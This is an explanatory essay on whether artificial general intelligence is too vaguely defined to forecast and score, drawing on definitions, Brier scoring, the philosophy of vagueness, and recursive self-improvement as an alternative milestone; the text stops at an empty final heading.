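# Whether AGI Is Too Ill-Defined to Forecast, and Whether to Test for Recursive Self-Improvement Instead

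## What AGI, self-improvement and a scorable forecast are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about which tasks count, which people to compare it with and how reliably it must perform. Forecasters still publish dates for its arrival, and some executives say it has already arrived. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), noted that neither man had given a definition or a test.

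Some writers would rather ask the narrower question of whether AI has begun to build better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement (RSI). A forecast about AGI or RSI is worth scoring only if people can agree afterwards on whether it came true, and that depends on how its terms are defined.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI would destabilise the balance between great powers. Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used the term for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can take over almost any job in industry or war that has so far required a human mind. They did not have to resemble the brain or be conscious. He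 cared whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

The phrase spread from a different source, a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. Its working title was "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too edgy because, as he said in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI, meaning AI for one kind of task such as playing chess, is real AI too. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not choosing "strong AI", the obvious alternative. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", is an unfair name for a program as good at chess as Deep Blue, and philosophers were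 already using "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

So the term caught on as a contrast with what the new field was not doing, and it left open what would count as success. Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

That did little harm while every system was plainly narrow. Language models changed this by showing that a system can be general without being very capable. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), separates generality from ability: a pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic alone, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If AGI just means "not narrow", it arrived years ago, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said so in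 a 2023 essay. Most people who forecast AGI want a more demanding definition.

### Four families of definition

Some definitions of AGI are based on economic work. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed an "employment test", which would track the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Such definitions are appealing because economists already count jobs and wages. But "most" could mean most occupations, most hours or most of the wage bill, and AI could pass the halfway mark on each in a different year. The Charter's wording also doesn't exclude physical work, so read literally, it might require a system that outperformed every lawyer and programmer to outperform plumbers too. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI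 research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole approach because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic metrics. OpenAI now relies on the term less, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

Some definitions compare a machine's cognitive abilities with a person's, without reference to the labour market. Google DeepMind researchers created a grid called "Levels of AGI", which classifies systems by breadth (narrow or general) and performance. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult. According to *agi (disambiguation)*, an essay on the word's history, the researchers think most modern uses of "AGI" correspond to a system that is both "Competent" and general, and they do not require autonomy or real-world impact. Google has also used a stricter definition, quoted in TechRadar's *How Arthur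 C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026), of a machine that can understand or learn *any* intellectual task that a human can. A system that could never learn one such task could still meet the DeepMind definition, but not the stricter one. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, calls comparison with humans intuitive but hard to quantify.

François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. He thinks performance on tasks is the wrong thing to measure, because a system can perform well by memorising. His measure accounts for what was built into the system (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience), and how much the new tasks differ from anything it has met before (the generalization difficulty). Bennett reports that, on Chollet's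 view, AGI is a system that acquires skills at least as well as a human does. If two systems play a new game equally well, one after ten minutes of practice and the other after ten thousand simulated years, they may be equals on an economic definition, but the first is far more intelligent on Chollet's. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, similarly told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet.

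The last family of definitions is based on effects on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. He deliberately didn't specify which abilities this would require, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Even a machine that had all of them would not be transformative if law, cost or caution kept it in the laboratory. This definition probably comes closest to what worries policymakers, but it is also the slowest to check, since a revolution of that size may be obvious only well after it has begun.

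Surveys of AI researchers use still other wordings. A system could meet one of these four definitions and miss the other three, so a forecaster who gives only a date for "AGI" has not said which definition the date refers to.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which are then better at making the next ones. In its full form an AI system designs and builds its successor with no human involvement; in its partial form AI speeds up the people who build the next AI, and the speed-up compounds. (Usage is unsettled here too, enough that thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a round-up of recent forecasts, also covers a post on the nomenclature.)

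The idea goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
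4. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The step to the third line is hard to fault, given the definition. The fourth line needs an extra premise about the size of the gains. If each generation improves on the last by only half as much as the generation before it did, the total improvement never exceeds twice the first step. If the gains hold steady or grow, the total has no limit. Good's argument does not establish which would happen, and current debate about RSI is largely about that missing premise.

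Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" come. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, went back to the paper after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027. He had only seen people cite the paragraph containing these claims. Good opened the paper with a much less familiar claim, that the survival of man depends on building such a machine *early*.

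Good's machine surpasses people at everything, but his argument depends only on its ability to design AI. A machine that far surpassed people at designing AI but was mediocre at law, cooking and conversation would start the same chain. This is why someone might hope to forecast or test for self-improvement without first defining "general".

### Ambiguity and vagueness

"The bank is nearby" can be unclear in two ways. "Bank" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings, the side of a river and a place that keeps money, and you can resolve it by asking which one the speaker meant. "Nearby" is vague because its one meaning has no sharp boundary. For someone on foot, fifty metres is nearby and fifty kilometres is not, but at fifteen hundred metres reasonable people hesitate, and more information about the distance will not help them decide.

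Someone who needs a precise meaning for "nearby" can stipulate one, such as "within a kilometre". Philosophers call each admissible way of making a vague term precise a sharpening. "Within two kilometres" is another sharpening, but "within five hundred kilometres" is not, because it misuses the word. A bank across the road is nearby on every sharpening, so we can call it nearby without choosing one.

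"AGI" is ambiguous between the families of definition, and each family is also vague. Agüera y Arcas complains to Musser that many people now also use the term to mean superintelligence, having a soul or being conscious. Even if a speaker settles on the definition based on economic work, "most" and "highly autonomous" have borderline cases. The distinction between ambiguity and vagueness matters because forecasters who mean different things by "AGI" may not disagree at all, while those who share a vague meaning may disagree a great deal about the world and only slightly about which cases count as AGI.

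### How to score a forecast

To be scored, a forecast needs resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the predicted event has happened. They specify the event, the deadline, the source of the evidence and who judges it. Good criteria also cover unexpected problems, such as what happens if the organisation that runs a test closes down.

Decision analysts check such criteria with the clairvoyant test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but could not read the questioner's mind, could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails because the clairvoyant would see every machine of 2030 and everything each of them did, but would still have to ask which ones counted as AGI.

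A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee that a question passes. Consider "Will an AI model score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's benchmarks, puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. The AGI Society reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The clairvoyant would have to ask which harness counts. Whoever writes the question can prevent this by specifying the harness in the criteria, but only if they foresee the problem.

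An operational definition, meaning a definition by a test or measurement that anyone can apply, lets the clairvoyant answer the question, but the result may not reflect what people cared about. For example, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-3, warns that even a perfect score on that benchmark would not prove AGI.

Once the event has a clear outcome, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For one event it is

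(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster stated and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way.

The squaring makes honesty the best policy. Suppose that a forecaster really believes the probability to be q but states p. The score that she should expect is

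q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She has no control over the second term. The first reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so raising the number to sound bold or lowering it to sound prudent can only worsen her expected score. A single result says little about her skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 80% scores 0.64 one time in five. Scores become informative when averaged over many questions, which is a problem for an event that happens once.

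Scoring a forecast this way requires a value for o. Suppose someone gave an 80% chance to "AGI by the end of 2026". If the judge uses a definition so broad that the first language models already qualified, o is 1 and the score is 0.04. A judge who requires a second industrial revolution may well set o to 0, which makes the score 0.64. The forecaster's beliefs and the state of the world are the same in both cases.

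Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe an "illusion of consensus" around AGI, and some critics go further and conclude that forecasts of it are meaningless. Others reply that a probability can be useful even when the term being forecast is vague, just as being told that a bank is "nearby" can help someone find it. Another response is to ask instead whether AI has started to improve itself, which seems easier to check, though people dispute that too.

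## The view that an undefined term makes forecasts empty

Some critics reject AGI forecasts without looking at any evidence about AI. They object to what the forecasters leave unsaid:

1. A forecaster must say what would make the forecast true.
2. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" has not said this, because people do not agree on what AGI is.
3. So nobody can score the prediction in 2030, compare it with another person's, or work out what to do about it now.
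4. So the prediction is empty.

The weak point of this view is the word "empty", which could mean several things. In the strongest sense, "AGI by 2030" is meaningless, and a person who says it makes no claim at all. In a milder sense, she makes a claim, but nobody can score it. In the mildest sense, each forecaster can be scored by her own definition, but the forecasts should not be pooled, for example by averaging everyone's probabilities. Showing that the probabilities should not be averaged does not prove that they are meaningless.

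### Is the forecast meaningless?

A few critics call AGI meaningless outright. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote one of them, the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, who describes it as "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes". His reason, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), is that the idea of a machine with a generalised, human-like intelligence is fundamentally flawed. But if no machine could ever have such an intelligence, the right forecast for AGI by 2030 is 0%, which is still a forecast. Nobody could assign a probability, even zero, to a claim that used a meaningless term.

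Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, has a more careful argument for the harsh reading. Claims about AGI that don't specify the tasks are, on this account, "not false but undefined". To make such a claim definite, a speaker has to supply four things:

- the family of tasks
- how often each task comes up
- how to score performance
- the resources (computing power, time, practice and so on) that the system may use

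Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose a system scores 0.95 out of 1 on office work and 0.2 on physical work, and the pass mark for AGI is 0.8. If office work makes up 90% of the tasks, the system averages 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875 and passes. If the tasks are split evenly, the same system averages 0.575 and fails.

Majumdar also derives a stronger result, that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If the score is an average, a small change can do this only to a system that was already close to the pass mark. Replacing one task in a hundred, for example, moves an average on a scale from 0 to 1 by at most 0.01.

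The argument shows only that "this system is AGI" is incomplete. "It's three o'clock" is also incomplete, because it needs a time zone, but listeners normally fill in the right one. "AGI" is a bigger problem because listeners fill in different tasks, which is a reason to ask the speaker which tasks she meant. That question makes sense only if her statement already has some content, so the statement isn't empty.

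A critic who goes from "incomplete" to "meaningless" needs a theory of meaning, and the numbered argument doesn't contain one. The best-known candidate comes from the logical positivists, philosophers of the 1920s and 1930s who held that a factual statement has meaning only if some possible observation would count for or against it. "AGI by 2030" passes that test. If a war destroyed every data centre in 2027 and nobody rebuilt them, the prediction would fail on any definition that AI had not already met. A stricter theory could require a meaningful statement to be clearly true or clearly false in every possible situation. But "he'll be bald by fifty" would then be meaningless too, since some men of fifty are borderline cases, and that seems like a good reason to reject the stricter theory.

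### Is the concept incoherent?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and until recently Meta's best-known AI researcher, objects to the word "general". He said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence "makes absolutely no sense", because people use it to mean human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, develops this argument.

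They think that evolution made people good at the tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive our blind spots. They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better. In their view, Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

They then require a useful definition of AGI to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they reject the popular ones on at least one count each:

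- Definitions that cover every computable task are not feasible. Here they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, a result in learning theory by which no single algorithm works best on every problem.
- Definitions that take human abilities as the standard are inconsistent, because they call something general that isn't.
- The OpenAI Charter's definition is not assessable, because testers would have to check a list of economically valuable tasks that keeps growing.

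Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already answered LeCun in posts in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis concedes that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it has to learn. By "general" he means that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks human brains and AI foundation models both come close to this, and he finds it more telling that people invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are neither general nor universal, because our finite memory, time and attention let us handle only a small fraction of the possible problems.

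Neither side's argument bears much on whether AGI can be forecast. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, "general" is a bad name for human-like breadth. "Koala bear" is also a bad name, because koalas are not bears, but an ecologist can still forecast how many will be alive in 2030. Likewise, one can forecast when AI will match a well-educated adult across a stated set of cognitive abilities, whether or not those abilities deserve to be called general. Hassabis's reply defends the name but doesn't help forecast a date, because a system that could learn anything "given enough time" might not have learned much by 2030.

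Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks outside the human range. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This is an improvement in one respect, since people can time how long a system takes to learn a given task. But "SAI by 2030" is hardly easier to score than "AGI by 2030", because someone would still have to decide how fast is fast enough and which tasks outside the human range are useful. Goldfeder and colleagues say they have not yet defined usefulness precisely and leave that debate to others. They also called OpenAI's definition impossible to assess because of the list of tasks it covers, and "any task humans can do" is at least as long a list.

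### Can anyone score it?

The milder reading holds up better. Suppose that Ana gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2030 and Ben gives 30%. When 2030 ends, AI systems outperform people at most paid work, but they need far more practice than a person to learn something new. They meet the OpenAI Charter's definition and miss Chollet's. The Brier scores, where lower is better, are:

| Definition that the judge uses | Ana (80%) | Ben (30%) |
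|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Learns new skills as efficiently as people | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Ana was much the better forecaster under the economic definition, and Ben was under Chollet's. They could agree on every fact about the AI systems of 2030 and still disagree about who won. Unless they chose a definition beforehand, anyone scoring them has to pick one, and that choice decides the winner.

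But leaving AGI undefined prevents us from scoring a forecast only when the AI that exists at the deadline meets some of the usual definitions and not others. If someone in 1995 had given an 80% chance of AGI by 2005, we could score her at 0.64 without any argument over definitions, because the AI of 2005 met none of the usual ones.

Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, explained in 2026 why the differences between definitions of AGI now matter. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related points. When every system was far outside the cloud, the term pointed people in roughly the right direction. It might have stayed useful if AI had progressed smoothly, say from preschooler to PhD graduate, because a system would then have met all the definitions at about the same time. But progress has been jagged, with systems far ahead of people at some tasks and far behind at others. Today's best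 systems are therefore inside the cloud, meeting some people's definitions and falling well short of others'. Toner cites serious claims from April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while other serious people still thought it was a decade or more away. She thinks the term had "a good run" but that people should now name the specific milestone they have in mind.

### Can we pool the forecasts?

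Suppose instead that Ana and Ben did state their definitions, and that Ana used the economic one and Ben used Chollet's. Both forecasters did well, with scores of 0.04 and 0.09. But if a journalist averages their forecasts and reports a 55% chance of AGI by 2030, that number is neither forecaster's probability, because the two were forecasting different events.

The 50-point gap between them is just as misleading. If someone had asked Ana and Ben about both definitions, each might have answered 80% for the economic one and 30% for Chollet's, in which case they agreed completely. Conversely, two people who both say 50% may have very different expectations if one has a demanding definition in mind and the other an easy one.

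This objection depends only on forecasters using the term "AGI" differently, not on any theory of meaning, and there is strong evidence that they do. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compares three influential proposals for defining AGI: DeepMind's levels, a battery of tests adapted from human psychometrics, and Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system learns. Aguilera Briones concludes that these are three different quantities, not three estimates of the same one. Averaging forecast dates for them therefore mixes predictions of different things.

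*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked and revised, finds that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI. People with similar training who look at the same data often disagree sharply even when they use the same definition. Pooling forecasts that share a definition therefore still makes sense, despite the objection. People can also compare how forecasts change without averaging dates across definitions. The report also says that estimates have moved earlier on several different definitions.

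People may be able to act on a forecast even if it is unscored. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan if they judge it plausible, serious and hard to prepare for, without waiting for agreement on its probability. An AGI forecast could prompt the same kind of planning if it described what the AI can do. A planner given only a date for "AGI" would not know what to prepare for.

### Will researchers ever agree on a definition?

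Aguilera Briones doubts that better evidence about AI will bring researchers to agree on a definition of AGI, and draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Gallie was writing about terms from politics, art and morality, such as "democracy". People who understand these terms still argue endlessly about how to apply them, because the terms both describe a thing and praise it. Two people arguing over whether a country is really a democracy may agree about how its elections work but disagree about what makes elections worth having.

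"Intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. It is a term of praise, it has many components, people revise it as new cases come up, and rival users know that others dispute their usage. Gallie also expected rivals to recognise a shared example of the concept. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether AGI meets that condition and claims only a partial fit. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart similarly find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that definitions of AGI reflect incompatible values.

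To show how much depends on the definition, Aguilera Briones judges one claim under each family of definitions. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It can hold under a definition based on task performance if someone chooses the tasks favourably. On DeepMind's levels, the systems are on the lowest rung, "Emerging". The claim fails under the psychometric tests because the systems had severe gaps, notably in long-term memory, and under Chollet's measure because they did badly on unfamiliar puzzles. Under the economic definition, it can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers. These results apply to the systems of 2024 and 2025. Aguilera Briones also selected the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another assessor might well score the systems differently.

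If Gallie's idea fits, more capable AI will not settle what AGI means, but that would not make forecasts hopeless. Organisations that publish democracy ratings set their own criteria, so a forecaster can predict a country's rating for 2030 even while political theorists disagree about what democracy is. Aguilera Briones notes that a definition can suit one purpose and not another, and judges definitions by whether they could support a public ruling that AGI has arrived. A forecaster would favour definitions tied to measurable trends.

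Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of AI research, rather than define it better. They describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One applies directly to forecasts. When a concept is poorly specified, a claim about it can become irrefutable, because its supporters can reinterpret it after the results come in. Most of the others are about choosing goals badly, for instance choosing a goal because it attracts money, or without giving the people it affects a say. Those are reasons not to pursue AGI, but they don't show that forecasts about it are empty.

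A good definition wouldn't satisfy them either. They would rather the field had many specific goals than one grand one, and they think AGI's cultural significance makes it harder to tell hype from reality, however well anyone defines the term. They accept that contested concepts can be useful. Disagreement over what privacy means, for example, helps the concept adapt as technology and society change. That flexibility is useful in political debate, but a forecast needs its terms to keep the same meaning from the prediction to the deadline.

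### "AGI is not a milestone"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different complaint in *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They call the many definitions of AGI "a symptom, not the disease". People care about AGI because they expect it to have enormous effects, but they have to define it by properties of the AI system, which are only loosely linked to those effects. On this view, even a perfect, universally accepted definition would not give us a date worth knowing.

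Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the nuclear bomb, which they consider a real milestone. The Manhattan Project's success was observable, because a nuclear explosion leaves no doubt that the bomb works. The bomb also had immediate effects, helping to end the Second World War quickly and changing the balance of power. They argue that AGI will have neither feature.

To argue that AGI is not observable, they go through the ways people define it. A definition by economic impact describes the state of the world rather than the AI. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether we let it run large experiments on people, which they think we should not and will not do. A definition by human-like inner workings is hard to apply because we can't easily see those workings, and systems keep passing the tests that were supposed to reveal them. Definitions by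 behaviour usually rely on benchmarks, and developers can build systems that beat a benchmark but aren't much use outside it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue from history that the effects of AGI would not be immediate. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread through the economy, because businesses had to develop products, retrain workers and reorganise. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, so they conclude that a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and policymakers nothing to act on.

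Narayanan and Kapoor would call a forecast of AGI useless for planning even if it were precise and turned out to be correct, so their objection doesn't depend on whether the forecast has a clear meaning or can be scored. Their thesis is also a prediction about the world, unlike the argument from missing definitions, and it could turn out to be false. The historical pattern is good evidence about effects that depend on millions of firms changing how they work, but weaker evidence about effects that need only a few users, such as a cyberattack. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that capability is not power, and that people can decide how much power to give an AI system. That answer holds only if those who control capable systems choose to restrain them.

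The same thesis could count against treating recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a threshold, but on observability that depends on the form of RSI. Partial RSI has no equivalent of the bomb's explosion, since AI might speed up researchers by a tenth, then a fifth, then a half, without any particular day standing out. Full RSI is closer to the bomb, because a company should be able to tell whether its AI has built a successor without human help, even if outsiders could not.

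The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is weaker for RSI than for AGI, because the companies that build AI would also be the ones using it for AI research and wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. But Narayanan and Kapoor give other reasons to expect no sudden jump. They say that AI already automates a significant part of AI research, and that progress still depends on computing power, money, data that only people or the physical world can provide, and researchers' willingness to leave popular ideas for better ones. If those bottlenecks remain, AI could take over most research tasks without causing the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Even if AI methods did improve very quickly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect the rest of the economy to adopt the results at human speed.

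So their thesis is a strong objection to using RSI to predict when an economic transformation will happen, but a much weaker one to using it to predict when AI capabilities will jump. They accept that they could be wrong about the bottlenecks and that unbounded speed-ups might be possible, so they want early warning systems for RSI. Definitions of AGI would not provide that warning because, as they point out, we could have AGI while RSI was still far off, or RSI without AGI.

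## The view that a vague term can still be forecast

People have talked about self-driving cars since the 1930s without agreeing on what counts as one. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* describes some doubtful cases. A modified 1955 Studebaker could brake for obstacles, but it could steer only if someone had programmed each turn in advance. In 1995 a car drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. The lack of an agreed definition doesn't seem to have held the engineers back much.

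MIRI, a research institute, used this history to answer experts who refused to discuss human-level AI until somebody defined it. One of them, Pat Hayes, a past president of the main American society for AI research, declined to say when it would arrive because he did not think the idea was meaningful. MIRI replied that fields usually arrive at precise definitions late, but conceded that a term is useless if it carries no information.

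The car example helps engineers more than forecasters. An engineer can work on braking without deciding whether the 1995 car counts as self-driving, but someone who had bet on "self-driving cars by 1995" would want to know whether it does. Defenders of AGI forecasts therefore need to explain how a prediction can be informative when some outcomes would leave it unclear whether the prediction came true.

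### The heap paradox

Philosophers have studied vague words mostly through an ancient puzzle, usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek of the fourth century BC. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives it in this form:

1. One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
2. If one grain doesn't make a heap, two grains don't.
3. If two grains don't make a heap, three grains don't.
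4. The same holds at every later step, up to a million grains.
5. So a million grains don't make a heap.

Each step seems plausible, but the conclusion is false. The argument also works in reverse, starting with a heap of a million grains and concluding that one grain is a heap.

The same argument can be made about AI. No program of 1990 was AGI, and one tiny improvement can't turn a system that isn't AGI into one that is, so no number of tiny improvements will ever produce AGI. Anyone who accepted this would have to forecast AGI at 0% forever. In reverse, the argument implies that if any future system is AGI, so is a pocket calculator. Both conclusions are absurd, so the argument must contain a mistake, and the mistake can't be specific to AI because the same reasoning fails for wheat.

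### Truth on every sharpening

In the influential paper *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) argues that a vague sentence is true if it is true under every way of making its words precise, false if it is false under every one, and neither if it is true under some and false under others.

Suppose one sharpening of "heap" requires 50 grains and another requires 200. The 50th grain makes the difference on the first, and the 200th does on the second. Every sharpening has a grain that makes the difference, so the claim that one grain never does is false, even though no single grain makes the difference on all of them. Critics dislike that this account makes "there is a number of grains at which a heap begins" true, even though it isn't true of any particular number that a heap begins there.

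On this account, vague sentences still have logical relations to each other. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" is neither true nor false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no sharpening of the two words makes the blob both. Forecasts of AGI have to respect similar relations. If a forecaster thinks AGI is more likely to arrive by 2030 than by 2035, she has made a mistake whatever she means by "AGI", since anything that arrives by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. That mistake would be hard to explain if her forecasts had no content.

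The philosopher Timothy Williamson disagrees with Fine about what vagueness is. He thinks vague words have sharp boundaries, which depend on how everyone uses the words in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. On his view, a single grain turns a non-heap into a heap, but we can't know which one. This keeps ordinary logic intact, though even the view's defenders admit that it sounds implausible. The disagreement makes little difference to a judge scoring forecasts. On either account she can rule on the clear cases but not on the borderline ones, where Fine thinks there is no answer and Williamson thinks there is one she can't know.

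"There was no AGI in 1990" is a clear case because no system of 1990 met a definition from any of the four families. The sentence is true under all these definitions, so people can assert it without choosing one.

"AGI" is ambiguous as well as vague. Fine treats the two alike as far as truth is concerned, and calls vagueness "ambiguity on a grand and systematic scale". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, Michael Tye objected that an ambiguous sentence has to be disambiguated before it can be true. Even if Tye is right, a listener can learn from an ambiguous sentence. Someone in the middle of a desert who hears "there's no bank nearby" knows not to look for cash or for a riverside, without asking which the speaker meant.

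### Clear cases without a clear boundary

In a Norse myth, the god Loki bets his head with a dwarf and loses. When the dwarf comes to collect, Loki agrees that the head is forfeit but says he never wagered any of his neck. Nobody can agree where the head ends and the neck begins, so Loki keeps his head, and the dwarf sews Loki's lips shut instead.

"Loki's wager" is the fallacy of arguing that a distinction isn't real because its boundary is unclear. In *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, Boudry discusses the dispute over what counts as science, in which some philosophers have wanted to drop words such as "pseudoscience". But chemistry is science and astrology isn't, however we classify the cases in between.

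Nobody can say exactly where AGI begins, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that nothing clearly is AGI and nothing clearly isn't. A chess computer from 1990 clearly isn't. A system would clearly be AGI if it did every cognitive job better than the best person, learned new ones with less practice than people need, and had already transformed the economy. It would satisfy all four families. Someone who thinks AGI must be conscious might still disagree, but few forecasts depend on consciousness.

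Most of the critics don't commit this fallacy. Toner, for example, accepts that many useful concepts are fuzzy, including love, life, justice and freedom. Whether a fuzzy boundary ruins a forecast depends on how large the unclear region is compared with the distance to it.

### Los Angeles to the Bay Area

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared forecasting AGI to driving from Los Angeles to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. People may disagree about whether Santa Cruz, on the coast to the south, is part of the Bay Area, but a driver leaving Los Angeles can pick a road and estimate the journey time without settling that. The disagreement matters only near the end of the drive, because a driver on the outskirts of Santa Cruz can't tell whether they have reached the Bay Area until somebody chooses a border.

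Toner made the same point about distance with her "fuzzy cloud". Irving's comparison leaves open how much of the drive remains, but Toner thinks AI is already inside the cloud. She thinks "AGI" may have stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT turned out to be general without being at human level in most ways. She imagines three people discussing "AGI" today. One means OpenAI's o3 model with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. She calls the term "actively anti-helpful" because it lets them think they are discussing the same thing.

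So a reader can accept Irving's comparison and still side with Toner about the word's use in 2026. Both rely on the same principle, and the remaining question is a factual one about how close AI is.

An example with invented numbers shows how much closeness matters. Suppose that AI meets the easiest of the usual definitions in 2026 and the hardest in 2034. The midpoint is 2030 and the spread is eight years, whenever the forecast was made. What changes is the distance to the midpoint:

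| Year of the forecast | Years to the midpoint | Spread divided by distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 35 | 0.23 |
| 2010 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 2020 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 2026 | 4 | 2.00 |

Seen from 1995, the spread of dates across definitions is about a quarter of the time left until AGI. A forecaster who said then that AGI was 35 years away would have been off by at most four years under any of the definitions, which is excellent. In 2026 the spread is twice the time left. "AGI is four years away" could then mean that it's already here or that it's eight years off, and that difference matters to someone deciding what to do next year.

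Distance also matters because people are usually less certain about remote events. Let σ₁ be the forecaster's uncertainty about the date for any one definition, and σ₂ the spread of dates between definitions, both measured as standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance from the average). If the two are independent, her total uncertainty is

√(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Dates spread evenly over eight years have a standard deviation of about 2.3 years. If σ₁ was 15 years in 1995, her total standard deviation was 15.2 years, so settling the definition would have barely reduced it. If σ₁ has fallen to 3 years by 2026, the total is 3.8 years, about a quarter more than if the definition were settled.

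This gives defenders of the term a reply to Toner. If a forecaster is still unsure by fifteen years about when AI will meet one fixed definition, choosing between definitions gains them little, even in 2026. The RAND report on AGI forecasting found sharp disagreement among people who used the same definition, so at least some of today's uncertainty doesn't come from differences in definition. But the reply doesn't help someone who expects AGI within a few years, and such forecasts now attract the most attention.

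### What distance doesn't fix

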